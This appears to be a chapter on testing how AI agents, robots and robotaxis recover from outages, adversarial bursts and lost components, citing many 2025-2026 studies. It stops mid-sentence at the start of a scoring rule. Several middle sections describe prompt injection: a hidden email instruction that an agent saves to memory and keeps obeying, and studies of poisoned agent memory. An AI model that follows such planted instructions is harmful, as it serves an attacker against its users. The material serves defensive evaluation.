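On 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco, and driverless taxis run by Waymo stopped at junctions. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes send a request for a remote worker to confirm it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. So many requests came in at once that a backlog formed, and some of the waiting cars added to the congestion.

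In a later filing to the state regulator, Waymo (2026) said that some signals were dark by noon, but that requests did not rise far above normal until about 5 pm. The company said it suspended its service at about 5:55 pm and resumed it the next day, except where the power was still off. But the head of the city's emergency department told a hearing in March 2026 that problems with the cars began almost immediately, according to The Voice of San Francisco. The outlet also reported that Waymo had about 70 remote workers and that a city employee spent 53 minutes on hold on the company's emergency line.

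The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) reports over 1,500 stalled robotaxis. Waymo's filing lists 1,593 stops of at least two minutes but only 829 cars in the affected area, so some cars must have stopped more than once. Waymo adds that some of these stops had other causes, such as ordinary traffic. More than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. That share doesn't measure the harm done while the cars were stopped, and SFCTA reports that one ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes.

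Waymo reported that requests for help piled up, but this does not establish a metastable failure. The company does not say that cars repeated their requests, or that the overload continued after the lights came back on. A feedback loop is conceivable, since stopped cars cause congestion, which can cause more stops. Suspending the service would have interrupted such a loop, much as rejecting requests does for an overloaded server. Settling the question would require the number of requests and the response times for the whole evening.

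Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic signals. It can also mark an area as blacked out, so that cars there ask for help less often. The confirmation checks had worked in smaller outages, so the system would probably have passed a test with a few cars. A better test would simulate hundreds of cars reaching dark signals at the same time, with no more remote workers than Waymo has on duty.

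## Bursts of adversarial input

A burst is hostile input that starts and stops within a run, such as a misleading pattern that appears in a robot's camera view for two seconds or an email with a hidden instruction that an agent reads once. An attacker can aim a burst at a system's weak moments, whereas outages and delays are not targeted. A burst test should separately measure how well the system performs while the hostile input is present and how well it performs afterwards.

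Most robustness tests measure only performance during the attack because they keep the attack on until the run ends. In *Beyond Patch Removal*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran one such test on a simulated robot arm, and its success rate fell from 91% to 9%. That drop doesn't show whether the arm would have recovered as soon as the attack stopped, or whether the first second of the attack had already ruined the task.

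### Separating the attack from the interruption

Even a harmless disturbance makes a system lose some time and attention. To measure how much of the loss comes from the hostile content, the tester needs a matched control, a run with a harmless disturbance of the same length and size. For a camera, this could be a random pattern in the same place. For the shop's agent, it could be a harmless email of the same length. All runs should start from the same situations and have the same time left after the disturbance.

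Suppose the results are as follows:

| Run | Tasks completed | Loss compared with the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 90% | |
| Harmless disturbance | 70% | 20 points, from the interruption |
| Attack | 50% | 20 points, from the hostile content |

A filter that turned every attack into harmless noise could recover only 20 of the 40 points lost, but a tester who compared only the clean and attacked runs would attribute all 40 to the attack. With 100 independent runs of each kind, the 95% interval for the attack's share is wide, from about 7 to 33 points.

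### Robot arms after a hostile patch disappears

Wu and colleagues used this design on models that turn camera images and written instructions into movements of a robot arm. Their hostile input was a patch, a small image computed to mislead the model. It covered about 5% of the camera view. They saved the simulation at several points during the attack, removed the patch, and let the unchanged model continue from each saved state with clean images. They measured time from when the patch first had a lasting effect on the arm's movements, because a patch can be visible for a while without affecting them.

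The experiment had three matched controls. One used a patch of the same size with random content. The other two used no patch but added errors to the arm's movements, as large as those the attack had caused. In one, the direction of the errors changed at random, and in the other it stayed the same throughout the episode. The table shows how often the arm completed its task after the disturbance stopped, on a set of longer tasks, LIBERO-Long.

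| Time since the patch took effect | Attack | Errors in a constant direction | Errors in changing directions | Random patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | 77.9% | 92.2% | 97.4% | 94.8% |
| 0.4 seconds | 70.7% | 96.0% | 97.3% | 93.3% |
| 0.8 seconds | 64.9% | 94.6% | 93.2% | 94.6% |
| 2 seconds | 36.2% | 87.0% | 89.9% | 95.7% |

The model succeeded in every undisturbed version of these episodes. It normally completes only 91% of LIBERO-Long episodes, so the comparison apparently excludes tasks it would have failed anyway, much as the conditional recovery rate does.

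After two seconds, the attack had reduced performance by about 64 points. With the random patch as the control, about 4 of these points are due to the interruption and 59 to the attack itself. With errors in a constant direction as the control, 13 are due to the interruption and 51 to the attack (95% interval 38 to 62). The split depends on the control, but the attack accounts for most of the loss in both cases.

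On a second set of tasks, LIBERO-Goal, success fell from 96.8% to 39.3% as the attack lengthened from 0 to 2 seconds, compared with 85.4% for errors in a constant direction. In a test of 33 episodes, an older model, OpenVLA, completed 3.0% after two seconds of attack and 42.4% after two seconds of the random patch.

The cause of the extra damage is unclear. The attack tended to push the arm in similar directions from one moment to the next, but the errors in a constant direction did much less harm. Every failed run ended because the arm reached the step limit, and no object had left the workspace. Some of those runs might have recovered with more time, so the test measures only recovery within that limit.

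Restoring a saved state can also distort the results. The simulator's standard save left out the gripper's last command and other details, and these omissions changed the arm's next movement. A tester should first save and restore an undisturbed run and check that it continues exactly as it would have without the restore.

Wu and colleagues also trained a version of the model to withstand the patch. Switching to this version 0.4 seconds after the patch took effect raised success on LIBERO-Long from 7.7% to 47.4%. Switching after two seconds raised it to only 20.5%, so the longer delay removed about two-thirds of the benefit. The patch stayed in view throughout these runs, so the figures measure performance under attack rather than recovery after it. The results for each delay come from only 26 episodes.

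All of these experiments used one family of patches, inserted digitally into simulated camera images. Printed patches and physical robots could give different results.

### Attacking half of a run

An earlier study cited by Wu and colleagues stopped the attack halfway through. *ARB4WM* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested four agents that control simulated machines with a world model, a learned model that predicts how the scene will change. A world model carries an internal state from one image to the next, so a misleading image could affect decisions long after it has gone.

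The researchers disturbed all the images, the images in one half of the run, or every second, fourth or sixth image. The table compares one of their five attacks with random noise, using scores averaged over the four agents. The scores cover four tasks and several strengths of disturbance, including none. The highest possible score is 1.

| Images disturbed | Random noise | Attack |
|---|---|---|
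| All | 0.89 | 0.55 |
| First half of the run | 0.92 | 0.73 |
| Second half of the run | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| Every second image | 0.92 | 0.78 |
| Every fourth image | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Every sixth image | 0.96 | 0.95 |

The attack did more harm in the first half of the run than in the second. Zhang and colleagues conclude that early attacks corrupt the system's internal state, which affects later decisions. That is plausible, but the scores cover the whole run, including the attacked half. A system that earns 40% of the possible score during the attack and 100% afterwards gets the same average as one that earns 70% throughout, although only the first has returned to full performance.

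The start of a run may also matter more for the task. If a machine has to swing a pole upright before balancing it, an early attack delays everything that follows. A tester could isolate the effect of the internal state by scoring only the second half of the run, then repeating that half from the same physical position but with the internal state from a clean run.

### Instructions that outlast their source

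After a burst, a robot may be left in a bad position, while a language-model agent may still have the hostile text in its context. *AgentSys* (2026) points out that an instruction hidden in one tool result stays there at every later step of the run. The instruction can also return in later sessions if the agent saves it to memory.

Suppose an email tells the shop's agent to add a certain link to every reply, and the agent saves this as a preference. The agent will then keep adding the link even after the hostile email is deleted from the inbox, because it still reads the instruction from its saved preferences.

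In *After the Attacker Leaves*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this with personal-assistant agents that read a hostile instruction once. The agents could store it in a memory file, which the software loads at the start of every session, or in a list of scheduled tasks, which they carry out without a user present. The researchers then started five new sessions with no further attack. The table shows the share of all attacks that the agents stored, and the share they acted on in the first and fifth sessions.

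| Model | Schedule: stored | First session | Fifth session | Memory: stored | First session | Fifth session |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 93.3% | 76.7% | 70.0% | 66.7% | 44.4% | 41.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 60.0% | 56.7% | 50.0% | 47.2% | 30.6% | 36.1% |
| GLM-5 | 40.0% | 36.7% | 33.3% | 25.0% | 11.1% | 11.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% | 22.2% | 16.7% | 16.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.3% | 3.3% | 3.3% | 8.3% | 8.3% | 8.3% |

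The models differed greatly in how often they stored an instruction, but none showed a clear recovery over the five sessions. The small declines in the schedule columns amount to one or two of 30 attacks. Three of the models were also tested with a prompt that explicitly allowed them to inspect and edit their stored files. They stored fewer hostile instructions, but did not delete or change any of them in the later sessions.

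The test design partly explains this stability, since the stored files stayed the same and each session began with the same request. In the memory tests, that request always concerned the topic of the hostile instruction, so Xu and colleagues treat the resulting rates as an upper limit for everyday use. A matched control with a harmless stored instruction would show whether the agents follow any stored note just as readily.

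Other experiments also found that the effects can last. In *When Malicious Instructions Persist* (2026), several attacks still often succeeded after five harmless interactions. *Zombie Agents* (2026) reports that shortening or summarising an agent's memory does not reliably remove a hostile instruction. *MemoryGraft* (2025) planted false records of past successes and concluded that their influence lasts until somebody cleans or rebuilds the memory.

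### Measuring the effect of corrections

An operator who notices the problem may simply tell the agent to ignore the hostile instruction. Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Agent Identity Evals*, propose a recovery profile that measures how much of the agent's drift each such correction undoes. The tester asks the agent a standard question, such as what its main task is, before the disturbance, after it, and after each correction. The score after k corrections is:

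R(k) = max(0, 1 − d(k) / (d(0) + ε))

Here d(0) is the answer's distance from the original answer just after the disturbance, d(k) is that distance after k corrections, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If the disturbance moves the answer 0.40 away from the original, and two corrections reduce this distance to 0.30 and then 0.10, the scores are 25% and 75%. The full profile also includes the speed and stability of the return, but the definition has no formula for either.

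The score has three weaknesses:

- If the disturbance barely changes the answer, ordinary variation in wording can produce almost any score.
- A correction that makes the answer worse gets the same zero as one that does nothing.
- An agent can describe its task correctly and still act on the hostile instruction.

Perrier and Bennett tested the profile on agents built with one small model, GPT-4o-mini, and their results are hard to interpret. In the experiment designed to test recovery, their results table shows a score of 0 after three corrections, but they write in the text that strong corrections restored the score. They found that agents could plan well even when the score indicated no recovery. They also describe a test that disturbs an agent halfway through a task and compares it with undisturbed and corrected agents, but they report no results for it, and it doesn't include a harmless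 disturbance as a control.

Corrections leave the hostile text in place, as the retractions in Shnaidman's experiment did. *From Storage to Steering* (2026) describes a test for relapse in which the tester corrects the agent, leaves the hostile entry in its memory, and checks whether the agent follows that entry again in later tasks. Checking only one answer straight after the correction would miss a later relapse.

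### Removing the instruction

Deleting a hostile record can work well if someone knows which one it is. In *MemPoison* (2026), researchers deleted the planted record, kept all the others, and repeated the search and the question. More than 90% of the answers that had followed the planted record became clean. A rerun with the record still in place would show how many of those answers change without the deletion.

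Agents are less reliable at finding the entry themselves. In *MemSecBench*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) planted hostile content in 310 cases across 24 combinations of agent software, memory system and model. The content persisted in memory in 84.2% of all runs. The researchers then asked the agents to repair their memory, but didn't say which entry was wrong. In 56.1% of the runs with planted content, the agents removed or neutralised it and kept every harmless memory they needed.

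Chen and colleagues judged these repairs by the contents of the memory. They tested later behaviour in a separate copy that still had the planted content, so the results don't show whether the repaired agents behaved normally. A full recovery test would let the agent repair its memory and then give the same agent ordinary tasks.

A score for memory repair should penalise both leaving hostile entries in place and deleting everything. *memorywire* (2026) reports a score that takes the harmonic mean of the share of hostile entries removed and the share of usefulness kept, then multiplies it by resistance to the entries coming back. If a repair removes 90% of the hostile entries, keeps 60% of the usefulness and has a resistance of 80%, its score is 0.72 × 0.80, or 0.58. Doing nothing and wiping the memory both score zero. When an entry combined a hostile instruction with a useful fact, no automatic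 method could remove the instruction without losing the fact.

Deleting a memory entry can also leave traces elsewhere. In *MemCut* (2026), researchers deleted the entry in which a user had disclosed a fact, but 85% to 99% of such facts could still be recovered from the rest of the memory. Most of the remaining evidence came from other conversations, so an instruction that an agent read only once would probably leave fewer traces. *AfterDeleteBench* (2026) compares agents that saw and then deleted a piece of information with agents that never saw it. The same control would suit tests of hostile instructions.

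Removing adversarial text from an agent's history may itself hurt the agent's performance. *The Hidden Costs of Forgetting* (2026) found that coding agents can solve fewer tasks after losing harmless tool output from their history. If an agent performs badly after a cleanup, the tester should remove a similar amount of harmless text from the history of an agent that was never attacked. Comparing the two agents' performance would show how much of the loss comes from the attack.

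### Repeated bursts and chosen moments

A system that can recover from an isolated burst may never return to normal if bursts come too close together. Suppose a burst lasts one minute and the system needs four more minutes to recover. With a burst every 20 minutes, it performs below its normal level 25% of the time. With a burst every five minutes, it stays below that level the whole time, although the attack is present only 20% of the time. A test with one burst would measure a recovery time of four minutes in both cases.

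Testers should therefore try gaps shorter and longer than the measured recovery time, and repeat the same schedule with harmless disturbances.

Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that the gap between attacked images matters. Attacking every second image lowered the score to 0.78, while attacking every fourth image left it at 0.94, almost the same as with random noise. The researchers think that several clean images in a row let the agent correct its internal state. But attacking every fourth image also halves the number of attacked images. A test could change the gap while keeping the total constant by comparing one attacked image in every four with two consecutive attacked images in every eight.

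Average recovery time can also hide the moments when a system is most vulnerable. Suppose a robot arm recovers in 2 seconds at nine of the ten moments tested, but takes 42 seconds if the burst comes while it is inserting a part. The average is 6 seconds, which is a reasonable forecast for faults that occur at random. But an attacker who can see the arm will wait for the insertion and cause a 42-second disruption every time. Reports should therefore give the average result, the result for the worst moment, and the share of runs at that moment that never recovered.

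Finding the worst moment takes two rounds of tests, because the lowest of many results is partly due to chance. If a system's true recovery rate is 80% at every moment, and a tester tries 20 moments with 20 runs each, the lowest measured rate will be about 62% on average. The tester should pick the worst moment from the first round and measure it again in new runs.

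## Loss of a component

Some disruptions are permanent, such as when a supplier closes a web service, a motor in a robot's arm seizes, or an agent's process crashes and nobody restarts it. Waiting and retrying do not help, so a test has to show what takes over the lost component's work and how well the system can still perform.

### What takes over

| Replacement | The shop's agent after losing its order database | Level to compare with |
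|---|---|---|
| A spare copy | A second database with the same records takes over | The original baseline |
| A different part with the same function | The agent looks up orders in the courier's records | The original baseline, if those records cover every order |
| A changed plan | The agent asks customers to send their order confirmation | The best level still achievable |
| Nothing | The agent refers customers with order queries to the staff | The best level on questions that need no order data |

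A spare copy may be out of date. If the second database copies new orders once an hour, up to an hour of orders can be missing after the switch, so the tester should ask about the most recent orders.

The switch also uses up the spare. The shop's agent may return to its baseline within seconds, but a second failure would then stop it, and the performance curve doesn't show that risk. A tester can disable the second database as well, or at least report how many spares remain.

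### The best level still achievable

Suppose the shop's agent normally answers 90% of questions correctly, and 30% of all questions need order data that existed only in the lost database. If the agent still answers 90% of the other questions correctly, its overall score is 0.70 × 90%, or 63%. An agent that scores 61% has adapted almost as well as it can, but it would fail a test that requires a return to within five points of the baseline, as would an agent that scores 20% because it keeps querying the lost database.

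The best achievable score depends on what can replace the lost data. If customers can supply the missing details for half of the order questions, it rises to 0.85 × 90%, or 76.5%, and a score of 61% is no longer good.

To estimate the best performance possible without the component, the tester can run the system without it from the start and tell the system what is missing, so that an unexpected failure and the need to diagnose it don't lower the score. Other systems or a human expert can attempt the same tasks. The highest score, once confirmed in new runs, is a lower bound because a better method may exist.

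As with any recovery criterion, the tester should set this reference before the test. The report should still include the drop from the original baseline, because customers notice the 27-point loss even if no agent could have done better.

### Robot arms with a locked joint

Tests on a robot arm show how much the achievable level of performance depends on which part fails. In *Uncovering Vulnerability of Vision-Language-Action Models under Joint-Level Physical Faults*, Jo, Kwon and colleagues (2026) locked one joint at a time on a simulated seven-joint arm controlled by the model π0.5. They also tested a correction program that infers the faulty joint from the arm's recent movements and adjusts the model's commands.

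| Locked joint | Tasks completed by the model alone | With the correction program |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.6% | 97.0% |
| 0 | 57.4% | 72.2% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 37.5% | 56.1% |
| 3 | 5.1% | 5.4% |
| 4 | 85.2% | 87.6% |
| 5 | 86.9% | 91.2% |
| 6 | 66.7% | 73.8% |

With joint 0 locked, the model completed 57.4% of tasks on its own, but the correction program completed 72.2%, so more tasks were possible than the model managed. The result for joint 1 is harder to interpret because both methods scored zero. Jo and colleagues note that many tasks become physically impossible without this joint, which mainly moves the arm up and down, but the zero scores do not prove that every task is impossible. A motion-planning program or a human operator could try the same tasks with the joint locked to test this.

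Increased friction in a joint calls for a different reference. The original baseline is a reasonable target because the joint can still reach every position and the tasks remain possible. At the highest friction tested, the model completed only 55.1% of tasks on average, and 59.2% with the correction program, which had been trained only on locked joints.

The correction program also worked on a physical arm that had to pick up a bowl and put it down. With joint 4 or 5 locked, the model failed every trial on its own but succeeded in most with the correction program. The researchers tested the arm on only this task, and they avoided locking the other joints partly because repeated trials could have damaged the robot.

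Wu and colleagues cite a further experiment in which Jo and colleagues locked a joint of the robot arm for a set number of steps, then released it and let the model continue with a fully working arm. The longer the joint had stayed locked, the fewer tasks the model completed, so repairing a part doesn't guarantee recovery. Jo and colleagues explain that the fault moves the arm further and further from the positions the model was trained on.

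### Tools that stay broken

In many tests of tool faults, the tool soon works again. In Kraishan's experiment, for example, even the "missing" tool would have worked on the next call. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* tests something closer to permanent loss. It uses MCP-Injector, which intercepts calls that agents make through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools.

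The researchers based the mix of faults on 57,240 discussions of problems and code changes in 1,774 public projects that offer such tools. Permanent faults make up 91.3% of the mix, and all but nine of the 1,905 faults that occurred in the experiment were permanent. People probably report lasting problems more often than brief ones, so the researchers describe the mix as a stress test rather than an estimate of everyday conditions.

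The experiment had 1,350 runs, covering 25 tasks, two model sizes, three agent frameworks and three conditions, with three repetitions of each combination. An agent framework is the software that runs the model in a loop and passes it the results of its tool calls. The conditions were no injector, an inactive injector and an active injector. A language model graded the agents' work on a scale of 0 to 10.

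The average task score fell from 8.08 to 3.23 when the injector was active. The agents still finished about 93% of their runs, compared with 98% when it was inactive, so most of the drop came from lower-quality work in the runs they finished.

These scores compare each agent with its own fault-free runs, not with the best result possible with the remaining tools. This matters because some tools are easier to replace than others. A model's memory can reasonably replace a unit converter, but it cannot supply a customer's current order status. Scores fell by 97% on a task that needed live data about games but by only 19% on unit conversions. In one run, the larger model calculated every conversion from memory and scored 9.8 for fulfilling the task and 1.2 for its use of tools.

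The larger model showed no detectable advantage in fault tolerance:

| | 20 billion parameters | 120 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Runs finished without faults | 99.1% | 96.9% |
| Runs finished with faults | 95.6% | 91.1% |
| Score of finished runs with faults | 3.26 | 3.68 |
| Faults per run | 3.9 | 4.6 |

The researchers calculated what share of its fault-free score each model kept under faults. The estimated difference between the models was −0.01, with a 95% interval from −0.39 to +0.37. Across all runs, the average score under faults was only 0.40 of the fault-free average, so this interval is wide enough to include a considerable advantage for either model. ToolMaze's gain of 4.9 points in recovery rate for each tenfold increase in size would be far too small to detect here.

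Two models are also too few to establish a trend. Both belong to the gpt-oss family and ran on the same hardware with the same context limit, which may have hindered the larger model because it writes longer outputs. Without faults, their scores were nearly equal (8.37 and 8.13 on finished runs), so the tasks were too easy to show whether a more capable model would cope better with faults. The experiment gives no reason to expect a larger model to solve the problem, but does not show that size never helps.

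After a failure, one framework usually planned again with another tool, while the other two, LangChain and OpenAI's Agents SDK, more often stopped using tools. The framework that switched tools lost 0.93 points more than LangChain (95% interval 0.01 to 1.86), although switching seems the better response to a permanent fault. It also hit more faults because it made more calls, with 8.6 per run compared with LangChain's 2.3. The comparison therefore can't separate how well a framework handles faults from how many it hits.

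### Replacing a terminated agent

A group of agents can lose one of its members. Lee, Kim and Woo (2026), in *MA-Mesh*, describe a system that replaces a lost agent while the others keep their roles. It attaches a monitoring program, called a proxy, to every agent and works as follows:

1. The proxy passes a request to its agent and waits for a fixed time.
2. If no answer arrives, the proxy alerts a separate meta-agent that does not work on the task itself.
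3. The meta-agent creates a new agent with a refined description of the lost agent's role.
4. The proxy sends the same request to the new agent.

The system also replaces an agent that keeps responding but whose work repeatedly fails checks based on what the other agents need from it.

Lee and colleagues terminated agents at random on four sets of tasks. The table compares MA-Mesh with the best rival system on each set.

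| Tasks | MA-Mesh, no faults | MA-Mesh, agents terminated | Best rival, agents terminated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs with a graphical interface | 75.3% | 71.1% | 48.0% |
| Web applications | 59.7% | 54.0% | 20.5% |
| General questions that need tools | 32.7% | 29.9% | 14.8% |
| Graduate-level science questions | 67.7% | 61.9% | 35.4% |

MA-Mesh lost only three to six points. The paper reports an average advantage of 39.1 points over C+I, a rival in which extra agents challenge and correct the others' messages. However, C+I was not the strongest rival on the two software sets, and the advantage over the best rival on each set averages 24.6 points.

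C+I does not replace missing agents, so the result mostly shows that replacing a terminated agent works better than continuing without it. A comparison with a program that restarts the agent with its old instructions would show how much the refined role adds.

Termination is also easy to detect, because the agent stops answering. The proxies identified every terminated agent, but only 81% to 94% of those with corrupted instructions.

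If an agent is terminated right after it acts on an outside system, a new agent given the same request can repeat the action, just as a retry can after a lost confirmation. A tester should therefore also terminate agents at that point.

### When the spare fails too

A spare helps less if the same event makes both it and the original fail. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. Two copies of one model may both misread an ambiguous question, and two databases in one building can lose power together.

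Suppose a model fails on 100 of 1,000 questions, and a second copy takes over whenever the first fails. If the copies failed independently, both would fail on 1% of the questions, or ten. But if 60 questions are too hard for any copy of the model, and each copy fails on another 40 at random, both will fail on the 60 hard questions and about two of the others.

| Spare | Failures of the spare alone | Questions on which both fail |
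|---|---|---|
| None | | 100 |
| Same model, if failures were independent | 100 | 10 |
| Same model, with 60 shared hard questions | 100 | 62 |
| Weaker model with independent failures | 150 | 15 |

In this example, the weaker model is a much better spare than a second copy, which would correctly answer only 38 of 100 questions that the original failed. Real models from different developers may still share some weaknesses, so the tester has to measure the overlap by giving the spare the questions that the original failed. The calculation also assumes that the system notices every failure. If the original answers a question wrongly but confidently, the system never passes it to the spare.

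The MA-Mesh experiment avoided this problem in its termination tests. All agents and their replacements in the main tests used the same model, but agents were terminated at random, regardless of the question, so a new copy was as likely to succeed as the old one. An outage at the company that hosts the model could stop the agents, the proxies and the meta-agent at once, but Lee and colleagues assume that the proxies and the meta-agent always remain available. A tester of such a system should disable whatever its spares share, such as the model provider, the network or the program that performs the replacement.

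### Groups that share a resource

Agents can also lose something they all depend on. *Cooperative Resilience in Artificial Intelligence Multiagent Systems* (Chacon-Chamorro, Giraldo and colleagues, 2024) studies this in a simulated orchard. Apples grow back faster when more remain on a tree, but a tree that loses its last apple disappears for good. Each agent gains by picking apples, but the group suffers if they pick too many.

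Their cooperative-resilience score compares a disrupted group with an undisturbed one on several indicators of collective well-being, such as apples, trees, equality and how long agents go without food. For each indicator, the calculation has three parts:

- **Before the disruption:** this period counts as 1.
- **Failure profile, F:** the indicator's total from the disruption to its lowest point, divided by the undisturbed group's total over the same period.
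- **Recovery profile, G:** the same ratio from the lowest point to the end of the observation.

The score is the average of the three, weighted by their length in time:

J = (t + F × Δf + G × Δr) / (t + Δf + Δr)

Here t is the time before the disruption, Δf the length of the decline and Δr the length of the recovery. Suppose apples disappear at step 100, the supply is lowest at step 150, and the test ends at step 250. If F is 0.6 and G is 0.8, the score for apples is (100 + 0.6 × 50 + 0.8 × 100) / 250, or 0.84.

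The indicators are then combined with a harmonic mean, which gives low values more influence than an ordinary average does. If trees score 0.90, equality 0.95, food 0.40 and the remaining indicator 0.84, the harmonic mean is 4 / (1/0.84 + 1/0.90 + 1/0.95 + 1/0.40), or 0.68, while the ordinary average is 0.77. The lower result reflects that having plenty of trees does not make up for hunger in the group.

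The score depends on when the disruption occurs, because the time before it counts as perfect performance. If the same decline and recovery followed 500 undisturbed steps instead of 100, the score for apples would rise from 0.84 to 0.94. Tests are comparable only if the disruption comes at the same step in each.

The method also rewards improvement from one disruption to the next. It averages two successive scores and multiplies the result by 1 plus the change between them. A group that scores 0.6 and then 0.8 gets 0.7 × 1.2, or 0.84, which is more than the 0.8 given to a group that scores 0.8 both times. In the 2024 experiments, trained agents scored higher after three mild disruptions than after two, which the researchers attribute to this bonus for improvement. The formula gives the same bonus when a later disruption happens to do less harm, whether or not the agents have learned anything.

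*Evaluating Cooperative Resilience in Multiagent Systems* (Chacon-Chamorro, Pinzón and colleagues, 2025) used the score to compare groups of people with groups of GPT-4 agents, each with and without communication. A program that picked apples without restraint was present throughout. The researchers also removed apples once, twice or three times, with a 30%, 50% or 70% chance of removing each apple, giving nine scenarios. They never removed the last apple on a tree. The main text does not give the group sizes.

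The human groups scored higher overall, and their scores stayed fairly stable as the disruptions became more severe. Communication helped them only slightly. The GPT-4 groups' scores fell sharply in the harder scenarios when they could not communicate. Communication improved their scores, but not to the level of the human groups.

The GPT-4 groups typically used up the whole orchard within 250 steps, so the researchers tested only people in a longer version with 1,000 steps and slower regrowth. On average, about a quarter of the apples and 60% of the trees remained. The groups that could talk scored above 0.79 in every scenario.

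The comparison mixes recovery with ordinary performance. The researchers used one shared baseline, built from the typical results of all four kinds of group, because each group behaved differently even without disruptions. So a group that always picks too many apples will score low even if the disruption doesn't change its behaviour. Also reporting each group's score against its own baseline would separate recovery from ordinary performance. All groups met the scenarios in order of difficulty, so practice may have offset some of the effect of harsher disruptions. GPT-4 is also an old model, so the gap may have changed.

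Anyone who reuses the score should take the formulas from the 2024 paper. The 2025 version does not divide the failure and recovery profiles by their duration, so its formulas, as printed, would not give a score of 1 to a group that matches the baseline.

Developers can also train agents to score well. In *Learning Incentive Structures for Cooperative Resilience in Multi-Agent Systems under Social Dilemmas*, Chacon-Chamorro, Giraldo and Quijano (2026) ranked recorded runs by the score and derived a reward from the ranking. Agents trained on a mix of this reward and their individual gains exhausted the orchard less often under disruption. For agents trained this way, how often they exhaust the orchard is better evidence than the score, because the score shaped their training.

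### Parts inside a neural network

A neural network can partly compensate for losing one of its parts. A language model processes text through a series of layers, and each layer adds to a running result that the model uses to predict the next word. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when researchers disabled one attention layer, which combines information from different places in the text, another layer compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, a technique that switches off random parts of a model during training and could have taught it to cope with missing parts.

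In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) examined attention heads, the smaller parts that make up an attention layer. They measured how much each head directly raises the model's score for the correct next word, then disabled the head and measured how far the score fell. If a head contributes 0.5 and the score falls by only 0.2, later parts of the model have made up for the other 0.3, an effect the researchers call self-repair.

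Self-repair occurred in models of several families and sizes, but it was incomplete and unreliable. The amount of repair varied greatly from one word to the next, even for the same head. Sometimes the model overcompensated and predicted the correct word more strongly than before.

Some of the compensation is a side effect of the model rescaling its running result to a standard size before making its prediction. Removing a head usually makes that result smaller, so the rescaling enlarges what the other parts contributed. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this may account for about 30% of self-repair. Some compensation also comes from neurons that normally cancel part of a head's output and cancel less when the head is removed.

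Self-repair happens within a single prediction, so it resembles fault tolerance more than recovery over time. The experiments measured the score of the next word, not whether a model could still complete a task. They are therefore weak evidence that a deployed model would withstand damage to the hardware or files that store it.

Researchers can disable a head by replacing its output with zeros, with its average output, or with its output on unrelated text, and the choice also affects the result. In one small model, replacing a helpful head's output with zeros sometimes raised the score of the correct word, because zeros changed the rescaling more than the other replacements did. Testers should therefore try more than one method before concluding that part of a network is unnecessary.

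## Unsafe behaviour during the failure

Recovery time measures how long performance takes to return, but harm depends on what the system does in the meantime. A system that recovers faster can therefore do more damage than a slower one. Some damage also remains after the system recovers. An injury can't be undone, although a supplier can refund a duplicate payment like those in *UndoBench*.

### A fast recovery that fails the test

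A warehouse robot is moving at 1.5 metres a second, 1.2 metres from an obstacle, when its distance sensor fails. Two control systems respond differently.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Response | Drives on | Notices the loss after 0.2 seconds and brakes at 3 metres per second squared |
| Distance covered | 1.2 metres, then a collision | 0.30 metres before braking and 0.375 while braking, or about 0.68 in total |
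| After 0.8 seconds | Hits the obstacle at full speed | Has been standing still for 0.1 seconds, about half a metre short |
| Recovery | Regains its sensor after 1 second | Resumes work about a minute later |

System A recovers about 60 times as fast but fails the test because it collided 0.2 seconds before the sensor returned. A tester who recorded only the sensor signal would miss the collision and see a one-second gap followed by a full recovery.

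### Time to hazard

The time to hazard is the shortest time from the start of a fault to a possible harmful event if nothing intervenes. For the robot it is 1.2 / 1.5, or 0.8 seconds. The concept comes from ISO 26262, the international safety standard for electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, where its name is the fault tolerant time interval. Jones, Gangadhar and colleagues (2024) explain in *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals* that a vehicle's safety mechanisms must detect a dangerous fault and react to it within this interval.

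*Correct and Control Complex IoT Systems* (2020) adapts the standard's division of the interval into two parts. Detection time runs from the fault to its detection, and reaction time runs from detection until the system is in a controlled state. System B needs 0.2 seconds to detect the fault and 0.5 seconds to stop, a total of 0.7 seconds, which is 0.1 seconds under the limit.

For a braking robot, this rule is stricter than the physics requires. Braking delays the collision, so System B could take up to 0.55 seconds to detect the fault and still stop just short of the obstacle, but the rule allows only 0.3 seconds. The extra 0.25 seconds is a useful margin because a wet floor or a heavy load lengthens the braking distance.

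The time to hazard depends on the situation, so a test has to use the worst situation the system will meet. If the robot sometimes works 0.6 metres from an obstacle, the time to hazard falls to 0.4 seconds, and System B would hit the obstacle at about 0.67 metres a second. Limiting its speed to 1 metre a second near obstacles would prevent the collision, because it could then stop within 0.37 metres.

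Deciding when a hazardous event begins is harder than recording when the fault began. Jones and colleagues note that engineers usually rely on subjective judgement to decide this. They propose a hazard score from 0 to 100, calculated from factors such as distance, relative speed, acceleration and visibility. The tester injects faults, measures how long the score takes to pass a threshold each time, and uses the shortest time for each hazard. People still have to choose the threshold, and a higher one gives a longer time. The shortest measured time may also be too long if the tests left out the worst situation.

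Dividing the interval also takes judgement. *A Fault Tolerant Time Interval Process for Functional Safety Development* (2019) observes that ISO 26262 calls for an appropriate division but gives very little guidance on how to make it. Detection time is the critical part for silent faults, because a system that doesn't detect a wrong value never starts to react.

For a software agent, the time to hazard ends at the first harmful action outside its own records. If the shop's agent loses its database at 10:00:00 and books an unnecessary parcel at 10:00:20, the time to hazard is 20 seconds. The shop can lengthen it, without improving the agent, by holding every booking for ten minutes before sending it to the courier. During that delay, a check on the order data or a member of staff could cancel the booking.

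### A scoring rule

Limits on harm should come first, and recovery times should matter only for the systems that meet them. The rule has four steps:

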